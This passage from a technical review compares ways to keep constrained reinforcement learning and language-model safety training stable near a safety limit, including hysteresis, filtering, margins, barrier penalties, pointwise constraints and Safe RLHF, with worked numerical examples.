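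The lower threshold has no effect unless it is below the value of w after the first safety update. For example, if safety updates stopped at 0.8, the first one would take w from 1.05 to 0.75 and end the safety phase, as under the plain switch.

Hysteresis is also an inefficient way to reduce violations when measurements are exact. A single threshold set with a margin, at w = 0.9, would give a cycle from 0.65 to 0.95 with no violations and a higher average of 0.80.

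Hysteresis still roughly halves the rates of switching and violation when each measurement of g has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier noisy example. Switches fall from 49 to 22 per hundred updates, and violations fall from 21% of policies to just under 10%.

The benefit is larger when noise causes most of the switching. In the earlier example, a language model answers exactly 5% of harmful requests and is tested on 200 prompts at a time. With a single threshold, noise alone causes a change between safety and performance training after nearly half of all measurements. If safety training stops only when the measured rate is 2% or less, a change follows only about 5% of measurements. But the switch would then select safety training 94% of the time for a model exactly at the limit. In real training, those safety updates would push the model well below the limit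 before performance training resumed.

*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents CPPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses hysteresis to prevent frequent switching. Its normal update looks for the best nearby policy that it estimates to be within the limit. When the measured cost exceeds the limit, CPPO switches to a recovery update and continues with it until the cost falls below a lower threshold.

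CPPO's recovery update accounts for reward, unlike a pure safety update. If some nearby policy meets the limit without losing reward, CPPO lowers the cost as far as it can without reducing reward. If no such policy exists, it moves towards the permitted region in the direction that loses the least reward. This could reduce the performance lost in the wider swings that hysteresis causes.

CPPO met the limit in all five simulated robot tasks, with four or six runs per task. Its reward was similar to or better than that of the other constrained methods in three of them. An older method, CPO, earned the most reward in the other two but generally failed to meet the limit.

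Xuan and colleagues tested the recovery mechanism by removing it on a task in which a simple robot moves in a circle. Reward increased, but the cost rose to 15, well over the limit, which shows that CPPO needs some form of recovery. The result is only weak evidence about hysteresis, because they removed the whole recovery update along with the lower threshold. Keeping the recovery update and setting both thresholds to the same value would isolate the effect of hysteresis, especially if they also counted the switches.

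de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, apply hysteresis to a policy's actions. Their example is a vehicle that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Near the boundary between the two choices, noise in its measured position can put it on the wrong side of that boundary, so the choice can keep changing. With hysteresis, the vehicle has to move clearly past the boundary before the choice changes. The noise problem is the same as in training, but this work concerns decisions while the vehicle is driving and so doesn't show that hysteresis improves policy updates.

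### Filtering the measurements

A filter combines several measurements before the program decides which update to make. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* compares three estimates of the constraint value:

- Direct switching uses only the latest measurement.
- Momentum switching uses a running average, (1 − α) × the previous estimate + α × the latest measurement.
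- STORM, named after an existing noise-reduction technique, also corrects the previous estimate for the latest change in the policy.

Suppose α is 0.2. If the policy stays the same, the running average cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third. For the language model, this reduces the noise as much as testing 1,800 prompts each time instead of 200. But if the policy changes steadily, the estimate is four updates behind.

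In the one-parameter example without noise, a policy that starts at w = 0.05 climbs to 1.45 before the first safety update when the switch is delayed, compared with 1.05 under the plain switch. It then settles into a cycle between 0.65 and 1.25. The swing is 0.6, as it was with hysteresis, but the delay extends it upwards as well as downwards, so three in eight policies are over the limit instead of one in eight.

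STORM removes most of this delay. It tests the current and previous policies on the same sample and adds the difference to the old estimate before averaging. For a language model, that means giving the same prompts to two successive checkpoints. The two results share much of their sampling noise, so their difference can be accurate even if neither result is.

In the noise-free example, the correction is exact, so STORM reproduces the hard switch's original cycle between 0.75 and 1.05. Filtering can therefore prevent false switches, but not chattering caused by full-sized updates. It also requires the program to keep the previous policy and test two policies each time. Sharing samples between the two policies is harder in reinforcement learning, because they may lead to different situations.

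The convergence theorems show a similar trade-off. With a fixed number of samples per measurement, direct switching has an error that more training cannot remove. Momentum removes this error in convex problems, but halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many updates. It takes about eight times as many with STORM and four times as many with the ideal hard switch, which uses exact measurements.

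Momentum also requires smaller steps, so that the policy doesn't move too far ahead of the estimate. For a run of 10,000 updates, the theorem uses a weight of 1% for each new measurement and a step size roughly a tenth of the one for direct switching. As with the other switching theorems, the guarantee applies to an average of policies, not the last one.

One experiment compared the three estimates on a medical classification task spread over 20 clients. In each round, only six clients measured the constraint, using one data sample each. Direct switching did not meet the limit in the time allowed. Momentum and STORM did, about as quickly as a version that used all the data, but their results varied more.

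On a second task, which required similar predictions for two demographic groups, direct switching was too strict and gave up accuracy unnecessarily. Momentum and STORM met the limit with lower loss. Noise can therefore make a hard switch too lax or too strict, depending on the task. The reported results do not include how often each method switched.

Taking more samples per measurement also reduces noise, without adding delay. It is the better choice when testing takes little time compared with training. If each measurement requires many long robot episodes, a filter may be the only practical option.

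### Smaller steps and minimum dwell times

When measurements are exact, smaller steps shrink the swing of a hard switch in proportion to the step size. But they still leave one policy in four over the limit, as in the earlier one-parameter example, and training still switches once every two updates.

With noisy measurements, smaller steps reduce violations more and the size of the swing less. If the standard deviation of the noise is 0.3, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of policies over the limit from 21% to about 2%. Because of the noise, a policy just below the limit sometimes receives a safety update and one just above it sometimes receives a performance update, so many small updates together act like a soft switch. The policy stays around w = 0.93, but the spread around that value shrinks only about fourfold when the steps are ten times smaller.

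The usual compromise is step decay, which starts with large steps and shrinks them over time. If the k-th step size is 0.1/√k, a policy that starts at w = 0.05 crosses the limit after 30 updates, compared with 10 for a constant step size of 0.1. After 1,000 updates, its swing is below 0.01. With a faster decay of 0.1/k, the policy takes about 7,500 updates to reach the limit. Decay also makes training slow to respond if the data or the limit changes later.

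Another option is to adjust only the safety step. In the example, dividing the violation by the squared length of the safety gradient gives a step size that returns the policy exactly to the limit. The policy then alternates between 1.0 and 1.1, a swing of only 0.1, but half the policies are over the limit and none is below it. *CSPO* (2026), a primal-dual method, also uses the length of the constraint's gradient to scale the safety correction and reduce overshoot. It reports steadier recovery from violations than other strong methods on navigation and movement tasks. A stronger setting returns the policy to the permitted region faster but lowers reward.

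With a minimum dwell time, the program must make a set number of updates of one kind before it may switch. With a minimum of two, the one-parameter policy follows the same eight-value cycle as with hysteresis. With a minimum of five, the program switches only 10 times per hundred updates, and one policy in 20 is over the limit, but w falls as low as −0.45 and averages just 0.30.

Dwell times can also make safety worse, because a minimum number of performance updates may force the policy further over the limit. Suppose the constraint is g = (w − 1)/3, so that safety updates are smaller than performance updates. With a minimum of five updates, a policy at 0.98 climbs to 1.48 and needs 15 safety updates to get back under the limit. In that cycle, 19 of the 20 policies are over the limit. Applying the minimum only to safety updates avoids this.

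A dwell time's main advantage is that it caps the switching rate however noisy the measurements are. It can also save computation, since the program needs no new measurement while a switch is forbidden. Hysteresis doesn't cap the switching rate, but it responds to the cost itself, so it doesn't continue safety training long after the cost has fallen. In industrial control, *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* reports that dwell times and similar restrictions are usually unnecessary if the inactive controllers follow the active one closely enough for a smooth changeover. A hard switch between gradients isn't smooth, so this conclusion may not apply to training.

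### The five changes in the same example

The table compares five ways to change the hard switch, using the one-parameter example with exact measurements. The numbers are for the policy after it has settled into its final cycle or resting point.

| Change | Range of w (the limit is 1) | Switches per 100 updates | Policies over the limit | Average w | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard switch, step size 0.1) | 0.75 to 1.05 | 50 | 25% | 0.90 | Constant chattering |
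| Soft switching, β = 1 | 0.75 | None | 0% | 0.75 | Stops short of the limit |
| Hysteresis, stopping at 0.5 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 25 | 12.5% | 0.75 | Larger swings, less performance |
| Filtering by momentum, α = 0.2 | 0.65 to 1.25 | 25 | 37.5% | 0.95 | Delay, larger violations |
| Smaller steps, 0.01 | 0.975 to 1.005 | 50 | 25% | 0.99 | About ten times slower |
| Minimum dwell time of five updates | −0.45 to 1.05 | 10 | 5% | 0.30 | Very large swings |

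## Is ending at the safety limit a fault, and how much margin is worth its cost?

Ending at the limit is often correct. If a policy can earn more reward only by incurring more cost, the best permitted policy has a cost equal to the limit, and a good training method should find it. Ending there becomes a fault when the measured cost is a poor guide to actual harm. The test may be too noisy, deployment may differ from training, or an acceptable average may hide a few very harmful cases. A safety margin protects against noise and, if it is wide enough, against a change of conditions, but it does much less about the rare harmful cases.

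### Why the best policy is often at the limit

Optimisation theory expresses this as complementary slackness. At the best permitted policy, under mild technical conditions,

λ* × g = 0,

where λ* is the correct multiplier and g is the constraint value. If λ* is positive, g must be zero, so the policy is at the limit. If g is negative, λ* must be zero, so the limit has no effect on the solution. In the one-parameter example, λ* is 1/3 and the best permitted policy is at w = 1, where g = 0. If performance were −(w − 0.5)² instead of w, the best policy would be at w = 0.5, well inside the limit, and λ* would be zero.

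When the limit applies to the average cost, an example leads to the same result. Suppose a cautious policy has an average cost of 20, the limit is 25, and a faster policy earns more reward at an average cost of 45. The designers could use the faster policy in a randomly chosen fifth of all episodes. The average cost would then be 25 and the average reward would rise, so the cautious policy was not the best permitted one.

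We can use this argument to show that a policy has stopped too early. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with a cost limit of 25. Its method got an average reward of 992 at a cost of 4.4, and an older method, IPO, got 1,175 at a cost of 54. Using the IPO policy in 41% of episodes and the P2BPO policy in the rest would give a reward of about 1,067 at a cost just under 25. But on a running humanoid, every method the paper tested had a cost of zero, so the limit was not holding any of the policies back.

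In several experiments, policies end at the safety limit where theory predicts they will. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which searches near the current policy for the best one it estimates to be within the limit. In all the paper's tasks, CPO drove the constrained cost almost directly to the limit. Training without a constraint broke the limit in the same tasks, which confirms that the limit was restricting reward.

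Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, FCPO, on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and four settings of its penalty. In six of the tasks, the final training costs were all between 20.6 and 25.8.

### How far below the limit must a policy be to pass a test?

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. The average over a test of 100 episodes then has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2. A policy with a true cost of exactly 25 will fail about half its tests by measuring above the limit. To pass 95% of tests, its true cost must be about 1.645 standard errors below the limit, which is 21.7.

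A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. Dey and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals over 128 episodes. In their four navigation tasks, the intervals for policies with average costs between 20 and 28 imply standard deviations of about 6 to 27.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a policy is safe, since a policy right at the limit passes half the time. A stricter test that passes such a policy only one time in twenty, the same risk as in the earlier test on fresh harmful prompts, would require a measured average cost of 21.7 or less. A policy would need a true cost of about 18.4 to pass the stricter test 95% of the time.

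| Episodes per test | Standard error | True cost that passes 95% of ordinary tests | True cost that passes 95% of stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 21.7 | 18.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 24.2 | 23.4 |

Testing on four times as many episodes halves the margin, so when testing is easy, it is usually better to test more than to give up reward. The calculation assumes that the average cost over many episodes is roughly normally distributed, which is less accurate if a few episodes have very high costs.

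### Errors that more testing does not remove

If costs are 10% higher in deployment than in the simulator, a policy needs a simulated cost of 22.7 or less to stay within a limit of 25. The noise margin lowers this target to 19.4 with 100 test episodes and to 21.9 with 1,600. No number of simulated episodes raises it above 22.7.

A biased measurement has the same effect. If an automatic judge misses a fifth of a language model's harmful answers, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%. Judging more answers reduces random error but not this bias. Designers have to estimate this allowance separately, for instance by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions or by running trials in realistic conditions.

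A small change in how a policy runs can greatly change its cost. During training, Sun and colleagues' policies chose actions at random according to their probabilities. In evaluation, the policies always took the most probable action, and the researchers used new random seeds. On a task with a simulated cheetah, the cost fell from about 24 at the end of training to 5.1 in evaluation. On a swimming task, it fell from about 24 to 19.4. The change made these policies safer, but it also shows that a training cost near the limit can be a poor guide to the cost in use.

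### The price of a fixed margin

The simplest margin is a fixed amount subtracted from the limit. For small margins, the reward lost is approximately λ* times the margin. This holds exactly in the one-parameter example, where moving the threshold from w = 1 to w = 0.9 is a margin of 0.3 on g and the reward lost is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. As in the comparison with hysteresis, this margin ends all violations and lowers average performance from 0.90 to 0.80.

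This margin has to cover the largest overshoot, which is one performance update. With a step size of 0.01, the margin would only need to be 0.01 in w, and average performance would be 0.98. Reducing the oscillation first therefore greatly reduces the performance lost to the margin.

The same formula helps to choose between a margin and more testing. If λ* is 0.5, the margin of 3.3 for a 100-episode test lowers reward by about 1.6 units in every episode the policy runs. Raising the number of test episodes to 400 takes 300 extra episodes once and halves that loss. The multiplier at the end of a settled training run estimates λ*.

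The tolerance in Xu and colleagues' CRPO is the opposite of a margin, because it puts the switching threshold on the unsafe side of the limit. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 0.5, a policy at 25.4 still receives reward updates. Designers who want a margin of 3.3 would have to enter a limit of 21.2 rather than 21.7, because the tolerance raises the threshold by 0.5.

Achiam and colleagues argue for building in a factor of safety because CPO relies on several approximations. They prove a bound on how far one update can push the cost past d, but it is too loose to use for setting a margin. It contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 when γ, the discount applied to future costs, is 0.99.

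Their practical solution is to train a model to predict the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, and to add this probability to the cost at each step. Unlike a constant margin, the resulting margin is larger when the robot is close to danger. The added term almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the limit without it. In most of their tasks, the cost that settled at the limit included this term, so the true cost stayed somewhat below the limit.

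### Margins that shrink during training

A margin is most useful early in training, when the program's estimates are poor, and it wastes reward later. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, therefore starts with a large margin and shrinks it. It adds this margin to a regularised multiplier method, which damps oscillation.

For each episode after an initial period, they prove two bounds. Leaving out the error that regularisation adds, they are:

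- The violation is at most the training error minus the margin, or zero if the margin is larger.
- The shortfall in reward is at most the training error plus (H/Ξ) × the margin.

H is the number of steps in an episode, which is also the most reward an episode can give. Ξ is how far some safe policy stays below the limit. The proof mixes this safe policy with the best permitted one. Suppose the limit is 25 and the safe policy has a cost of 15, so Ξ is 10. Using the safe policy in a fifth of episodes brings the average cost at least 2 below the limit and loses at most a fifth of the difference in reward between the two policies. The same margin can therefore lose more reward when even the safest policies are close to the limit.

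To keep violations from accumulating, the margin must shrink no faster than the training error. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, FlexDOME's margin in episode t is proportional to t^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. This slow decrease keeps the total strong violation nearly constant however long training lasts, but the total shortfall in reward grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes. A separate theorem shows that after about 1/ε⁴ updates, the last iterate has no violation and a reward within ε of the best.

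The nearly constant total violation may still be large. In the initial period, the margin can be so wide that no policy satisfies it, and the proof allows for the largest possible violation in each of those episodes. The bound on the length of this period grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. The theorems also cover only problems small enough to list every state and action, and the algorithm needs a value for Ξ as input.

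Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the original was far too cautious. With the reduced margin, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while a plain multiplier method and a regularised one oscillated and kept adding violations. When the safety limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the regularised method. Without its regularisation, FlexDOME oscillated severely, so the margin alone was not enough to prevent oscillation. The experiment supports combining a margin with regularisation, but it doesn't test the schedule in the theorem.

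### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty begins to act before the policy reaches the limit. The classic version adds τ × log(−g) to the performance score, where τ sets the penalty's strength. As g rises toward zero, the logarithm falls without bound, so the penalty pushes harder to keep a policy that starts inside the limit from crossing it.

In the one-parameter example, the score w + τ log(−g) is highest at w = 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the policy settles at w = 0.9, or g = −0.3. More generally, the margin on g is τ/λ*, and the reward lost is about τ. A log barrier therefore keeps the lost reward fixed while the margin varies with λ*, whereas with a fixed margin the lost reward varies. If λ* were ten times larger, the barrier's margin would be ten times narrower, so the barrier gives the least protection where moving toward the limit raises the reward fastest.

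*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind and describes it as preventing violations before they happen, because it switches on as the policy nears the boundary. But a log barrier is undefined once the policy is over the limit. IPO, which uses one, had the high cost of 54 on the four-legged robot.

An exact penalty, by contrast, is zero inside the limit and rises linearly outside it. According to *CSPO*, it has the same solutions as the constrained problem once its weight is at least the largest correct multiplier. It therefore has no bias, but it leaves no margin, and its slope changes abruptly at the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a compromise, using a penalty that is defined everywhere and slows the policy as it approaches the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained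 Reinforcement Learning* addresses instability near the limit with a penalty that starts before the policy reaches it and increases gradually.

Dey and colleagues' P2BPO rounds off the corner of the exact penalty with a function called softplus:

(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βg)).

A smaller β rounds the corner more and spreads the penalty further into the safe region. With m constraints, this rounding provably changes the best achievable score by at most m × log(2)/β. For one constraint and β = 10, the change is at most 0.07. This bound applies to the training score, so it does not guarantee that the final policy is within the limit.

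P2BPO adjusts χ, the weight on its penalty, during training in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier. A positive χ can stop changing only when the cost equals the limit, so P2BPO leaves no lasting margin, and the softplus serves mainly to damp the approach to the limit. If χ were fixed, its size would determine whether there was a margin. The softplus slope at the limit is one half, so in the one-parameter example the policy would settle inside the limit if χ were more than twice λ*, and over the limit if χ were between λ* and twice λ*.

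The results fit this explanation. P2BPO's average evaluation cost was 25 on each of two circling tasks with a limit of 25, and between 22 and 27 on the four navigation tasks. In seven of eight tasks, by the researchers' count, P2BPO earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit, but several of its policies were close enough to the limit to fail a large share of repeat tests.

They also varied β on the humanoid task. With β = 1, the cost moved in slow waves like those of a multiplier method. With β = 100, it fluctuated rapidly close to the limit. With β = 10, the cost was steadier and the reward was higher. The best value depends on the scale of the cost, so 10 is not a general recommendation.

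### Safe gradient flow

Safe gradient flow slows the policy's approach to the limit. The method, from *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022), follows the ordinary performance gradient unless that would raise g faster than −αg, in which case it makes the smallest correction that keeps the rate at or below −αg. This maximum rate falls to zero at the limit, so a policy that starts within the limit stays there. Training can therefore stop at any moment and return a policy within the limit, a property called anytime safety.

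This guarantee is exact when training is continuous. Real training takes discrete steps, and *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (2025) warns that the guarantee may then fail. If the constraint is curved, a step that looks safe from the gradient can end outside the limit.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to reinforcement learning and call it RL-SGF. To account for the curvature, they add a term to the safety check that grows with the square of the step length. The update mixes the performance and safety gradients, with a weight that the program recalculates at each update. If the measurements are exact and the step size is small enough, every update of a safe policy gives another safe policy.

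In the one-parameter example, with a step size of 0.1 and α = 1, a policy that starts at w = 0.05 passes 0.90 after 23 updates and 0.99 after 45, and it never crosses the limit. The hard switch reaches the limit in 10 updates but then keeps crossing it.

With noisy measurements, RL-SGF guarantees only that the next policy is probably safe, given enough episodes. The number of episodes needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance takes about four times as many. The guarantee applies to each update separately. By a simple calculation, keeping each update's failure probability to about 1 in 30,000 gives a 95% chance that all 1,500 policies in a run are safe.

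Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a simulated agent that moves through a flat area with five obstacles. Over five runs of 1,500 updates each, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies had a measured cost within the limit, compared with 99.88% for CPO, or about three violations compared with nine. A primal-dual method reached 26.68% when its multiplier started at 0 and 85.37% when it started at 4, but its small fixed step sizes would make any multiplier respond slowly. RL-SGF also earned slightly more reward than CPO. If RL-SGF's policies had been exactly at the limit, noise would have put about half the measurements over it, so the policies must have stayed some distance below it.

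On a wheeled robot that started with an unsafe policy, 99.83% of RL-SGF's policies were within the limit, and its reward was clearly higher than CPO's. These two navigation tests are limited evidence of how the method would work on a large neural network.

| Method | Where training tends to end | Main requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | A chosen distance below the limit | Estimates of noise, bias and overshoot | Permanent loss of reward |
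| Decaying margin (FlexDOME) | Closer and closer to the limit, from the safe side | A small problem, with some policy strictly within the limit | Very slow in theory |
| Log barrier | Below the limit by τ/λ* | A safe starting policy | Narrowest margin where λ* is largest |
| Softplus penalty (P2BPO) | At the limit, once χ settles | A suitable β | No lasting margin |
| Safe gradient flow (RL-SGF) | Near the limit, from the safe side | Small steps and accurate estimates | Many episodes needed close to the limit |

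### When the average hides severe cases

All five methods in the table control only the average cost. In Sun and colleagues' evaluation, CPO's average cost on a circling task was 15.0, well below 25, but the standard deviation was 59.2. For example, a cost of about 249 in 6% of episodes and zero in the rest would give almost the same average and standard deviation.

Lowering the average rate of harmful answers does not necessarily help. Suppose a language model answers 1% of easily recognised harmful requests, which make up 95% of the test, and 81% of disguised ones, which make up the other 5%. The average is 5%. Training could lower it to 4.2% by reducing the rate for easily recognised requests to 0.16% and leaving the rate for disguised ones at 81%.

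Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, observed this pattern in a model that ranks search passages. The training objective favoured short passages, and the constraint required the relevant passage to score higher than each irrelevant one by a set amount. Tightening the limit on the average violation left the long tail of large violations in place. Raising a fixed penalty also reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones mostly unchanged.

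Their alternative is a pointwise constraint, which gives every training example its own limit and its own multiplier. The multiplier falls to zero if the model already handles the example well, and keeps rising if the violation persists. An average constraint has a single multiplier, which weights easy and difficult examples equally and stops rising once the average is acceptable.

The researchers compared the two approaches on three tasks by averaging the constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower values in the table are better, and the units differ between tasks.

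| Task | Worst 5%, average constraint | Worst 5%, pointwise constraints | Objective, average constraint | Objective, pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 120 | 2.4 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Deciding when to use software tools | 18 | 9.4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Pointwise constraints reduced the worst violations in all three tasks and improved the objective in two. For tool use, the objective was slightly worse, by less than the variation between runs, although Hounie and colleagues write that it improved in all three tasks.

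In the safety task, the model's probability of refusing had to be at least a set minimum on every unsafe training prompt and below a set maximum on every safe one. The objective kept its other answers close to those of a helpful but unsafe model. With these pointwise constraints, the model refused all the unsafe prompts in a held-out test, and its score on a standard test of helpfulness fell by 5%. With average constraints or the other methods, the score fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. A pointwise limit can therefore reduce helpfulness less than an average limit tight enough to produce the same refusals, because it puts extra weight only on the prompts that need it.

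Pointwise limits can be too strict, because the multiplier for an example that is mislabelled or impossible to satisfy can grow until it distorts the rest of training. The researchers therefore let each example exceed its limit, with a penalty that rises with the square of the excess. On a separate set of safety prompts, the strict version gave harmless answers 96% of the time. Two relaxed versions did so 77% and 60% of the time, but stayed closer to the helpful model. Relaxing the limits therefore involves its own trade-off between safety and performance.

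The tests used small models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the direct evidence about tightening an average comes from passage ranking. The training constraints cover only the training examples, so a new kind of harmful prompt has no multiplier of its own. The improvement carried over to held-out examples in these experiments, but Hounie and colleagues do not prove how many training examples that requires.

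## What happens when language models are trained by switching or with adaptive weights?

Switching and adaptive weights have both produced usable language models, but few studies show directly whether training oscillated. Several studies of adaptive weights plot the multiplier during training, and in most of these plots it rises once and then falls or levels off. The study that most directly applies a hard switch to language models does not report how many times training switched.

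### Constraint-Rectified Training

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and they often write far more than the problem needs. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (CRT; Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CRPO's switching rule to shorten this reasoning without making the answers worse. CRT treats short reasoning as the performance goal and accuracy, not safety, as the constraint, so its results can't show how switching affects harmful answers or refusals.

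Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of maths problems and generate answers from the model in training and from a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers for each model, A and A_ref.
3. If A < A_ref − ε − s, make an update that raises accuracy.
4. Otherwise, make an update that shortens the answers.

Here ε is the permitted loss of accuracy and s is a small extra slack. Wu and colleagues chose a relative limit because a fixed accuracy target is hard to set in advance. If the target is too high, the model has no room to shorten its reasoning, and if it is too low, training cuts steps the model needs.

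CRT measures each answer's length relative to the average and spread of the current model's answers to the same problem. An answer one standard deviation shorter than average therefore gets the same credit whether the average is 5,000 tokens (word pieces) or 500. So the push towards shorter answers doesn't fade as training proceeds, and a hard switch keeps crossing its threshold when the push persists like this.

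The researchers trained two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, on about 15,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set. They added a second stage, which reverses the roles by maximising accuracy while keeping length close to the level the first stage reached. The table compares CRT with a primal-dual version on the smaller model. The in-domain tests are GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

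| Method | In-domain accuracy | In-domain length (tokens) | Accuracy on four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.81% | 3,428 | 50.84% |
| Primal-dual, one stage | 82.28% | 2,461 | 50.10% |
| CRT, one stage | 84.52% | 2,550 | 52.03% |
| CRT, two stages | 85.35% | 2,499 | 52.43% |

The gap between 85.35% and 82.28% overstates the benefit of switching, because only CRT had a second stage. The two one-stage methods differ by 2.2 points. The primal-dual version's drop in accuracy came entirely from GSM8K, where it fell from 84.4% to 79.2%. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose slightly.

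Wu and colleagues write that a badly tuned primal-dual method can oscillate or become too cautious, but they don't plot the multiplier or give its learning rate. A final accuracy 2.5 points below the reference could equally result from oscillation or from a multiplier that rose too slowly to correct the loss before training ended.

CRT performed less well on Qwen3-4B. It cut the average length across six tests by 45%, but accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 85.6% to 82.9% on MATH500. Wu and colleagues don't give the values of ε and s needed to tell whether these losses exceed the permitted amount.

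They also don't report how often training switched to accuracy updates. They do plot the accuracy and output length of checkpoints. Length falls while accuracy stays roughly constant, but the checkpoints are too far apart to reveal chattering.

### How noisy is CRT's switching test?

CRT used batches of 128 and generated 16 answers to each problem. If a model solves 85% of problems, its measured accuracy on 128 independent answers has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/128), or about 3.2 percentage points. Two features of the test change this figure.

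Some of the randomness comes from which problems are in the batch, and some from whether the model happens to solve a problem on a given try. Giving both models the same problems removes most of the first kind from the difference between their scores. Averaging several answers to each problem reduces the second kind. Suppose each kind accounts for half the variance, and both models have the same chance of solving any given problem.

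| What the test compares | Answers per problem | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a fixed target | 1 | 3.2 |
| One model with a fixed target | 16 | 2.3 |
| Two models on different problems | 1 | 4.5 |
| Two models on the same problems | 1 | 3.2 |
| Two models on the same problems | 16 | 0.8 |

For a fixed target, the error is 2.3 points. Treating the 2,048 answers as independent would understate it as 0.8 points, because the 16 answers to the same problem share its difficulty.

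Wu and colleagues describe their test as using one answer per problem, although training generates 16. If the program averages all 16, the test's standard error is about 0.8 points at the start, when the two models are identical. It grows as training changes which problems the model can solve. Among the GSM8K problems whose answers had become shorter by the end of training, accuracy had fallen on 20% and risen on 24%, though some of these changes must be due to chance. If the change in success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

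If ε and s add up to 1 point and the model's true accuracy equals the reference's, noise would trigger an accuracy update more than a third of the time with a standard error of 3.2, about 30% of the time with 1.9, and about 10% of the time with 0.8. These false switches slow the shortening but don't harm accuracy.

A safety test could copy this design by giving a model and a frozen safe reference the same harmful prompts. It would probably need larger batches, because harmful answers are rare. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, 128 independent responses give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, more than a third of the rate.

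### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began multiplier-based safety training for language models with *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each reply as safe or harmful using 14 categories of harm. Workers agreed more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

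The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful replies a positive score and safe ones a negative score. The researchers first wrote the constraint to require every reply to be safe, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

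Training uses the same rescaled weights as Stooke and colleagues, and updates the multiplier by the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit).

The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The multiplier λ never reaches zero because the rule updates its logarithm. The extra λ on the right also makes λ change much more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a cost that stays 1 above the limit, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 23 to rise from 1 to 10. A long safe period shrinks λ, so the rule would then react slowly to a new violation, and the moving average would add further delay.

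Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, well on the safe side of the cost model's dividing line. The share of replies that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new adversarial prompts and trained new reward and cost models between rounds.

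A separate test better isolates the effect of the adaptive weight. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the replies. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF.

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier λ over training only for the first round, beside the moving average of the cost. λ falls once the model meets the limit, so the controller responds in the right direction. But the plot is poor evidence that the policy settled, because λ also falls during part of a slow cycle, and a moving average smooths out rapid changes in the cost.

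*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same multiplier rule and moving average to models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text, so the policy can't oscillate during training. Li and colleagues' optimistic updates directly address the instability of the last iterate in Safe RLHF.

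### What later multiplier curves show

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that λ rose while the model's cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost was below it. The run started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and had only 20 updates, too few to show a slow cycle.

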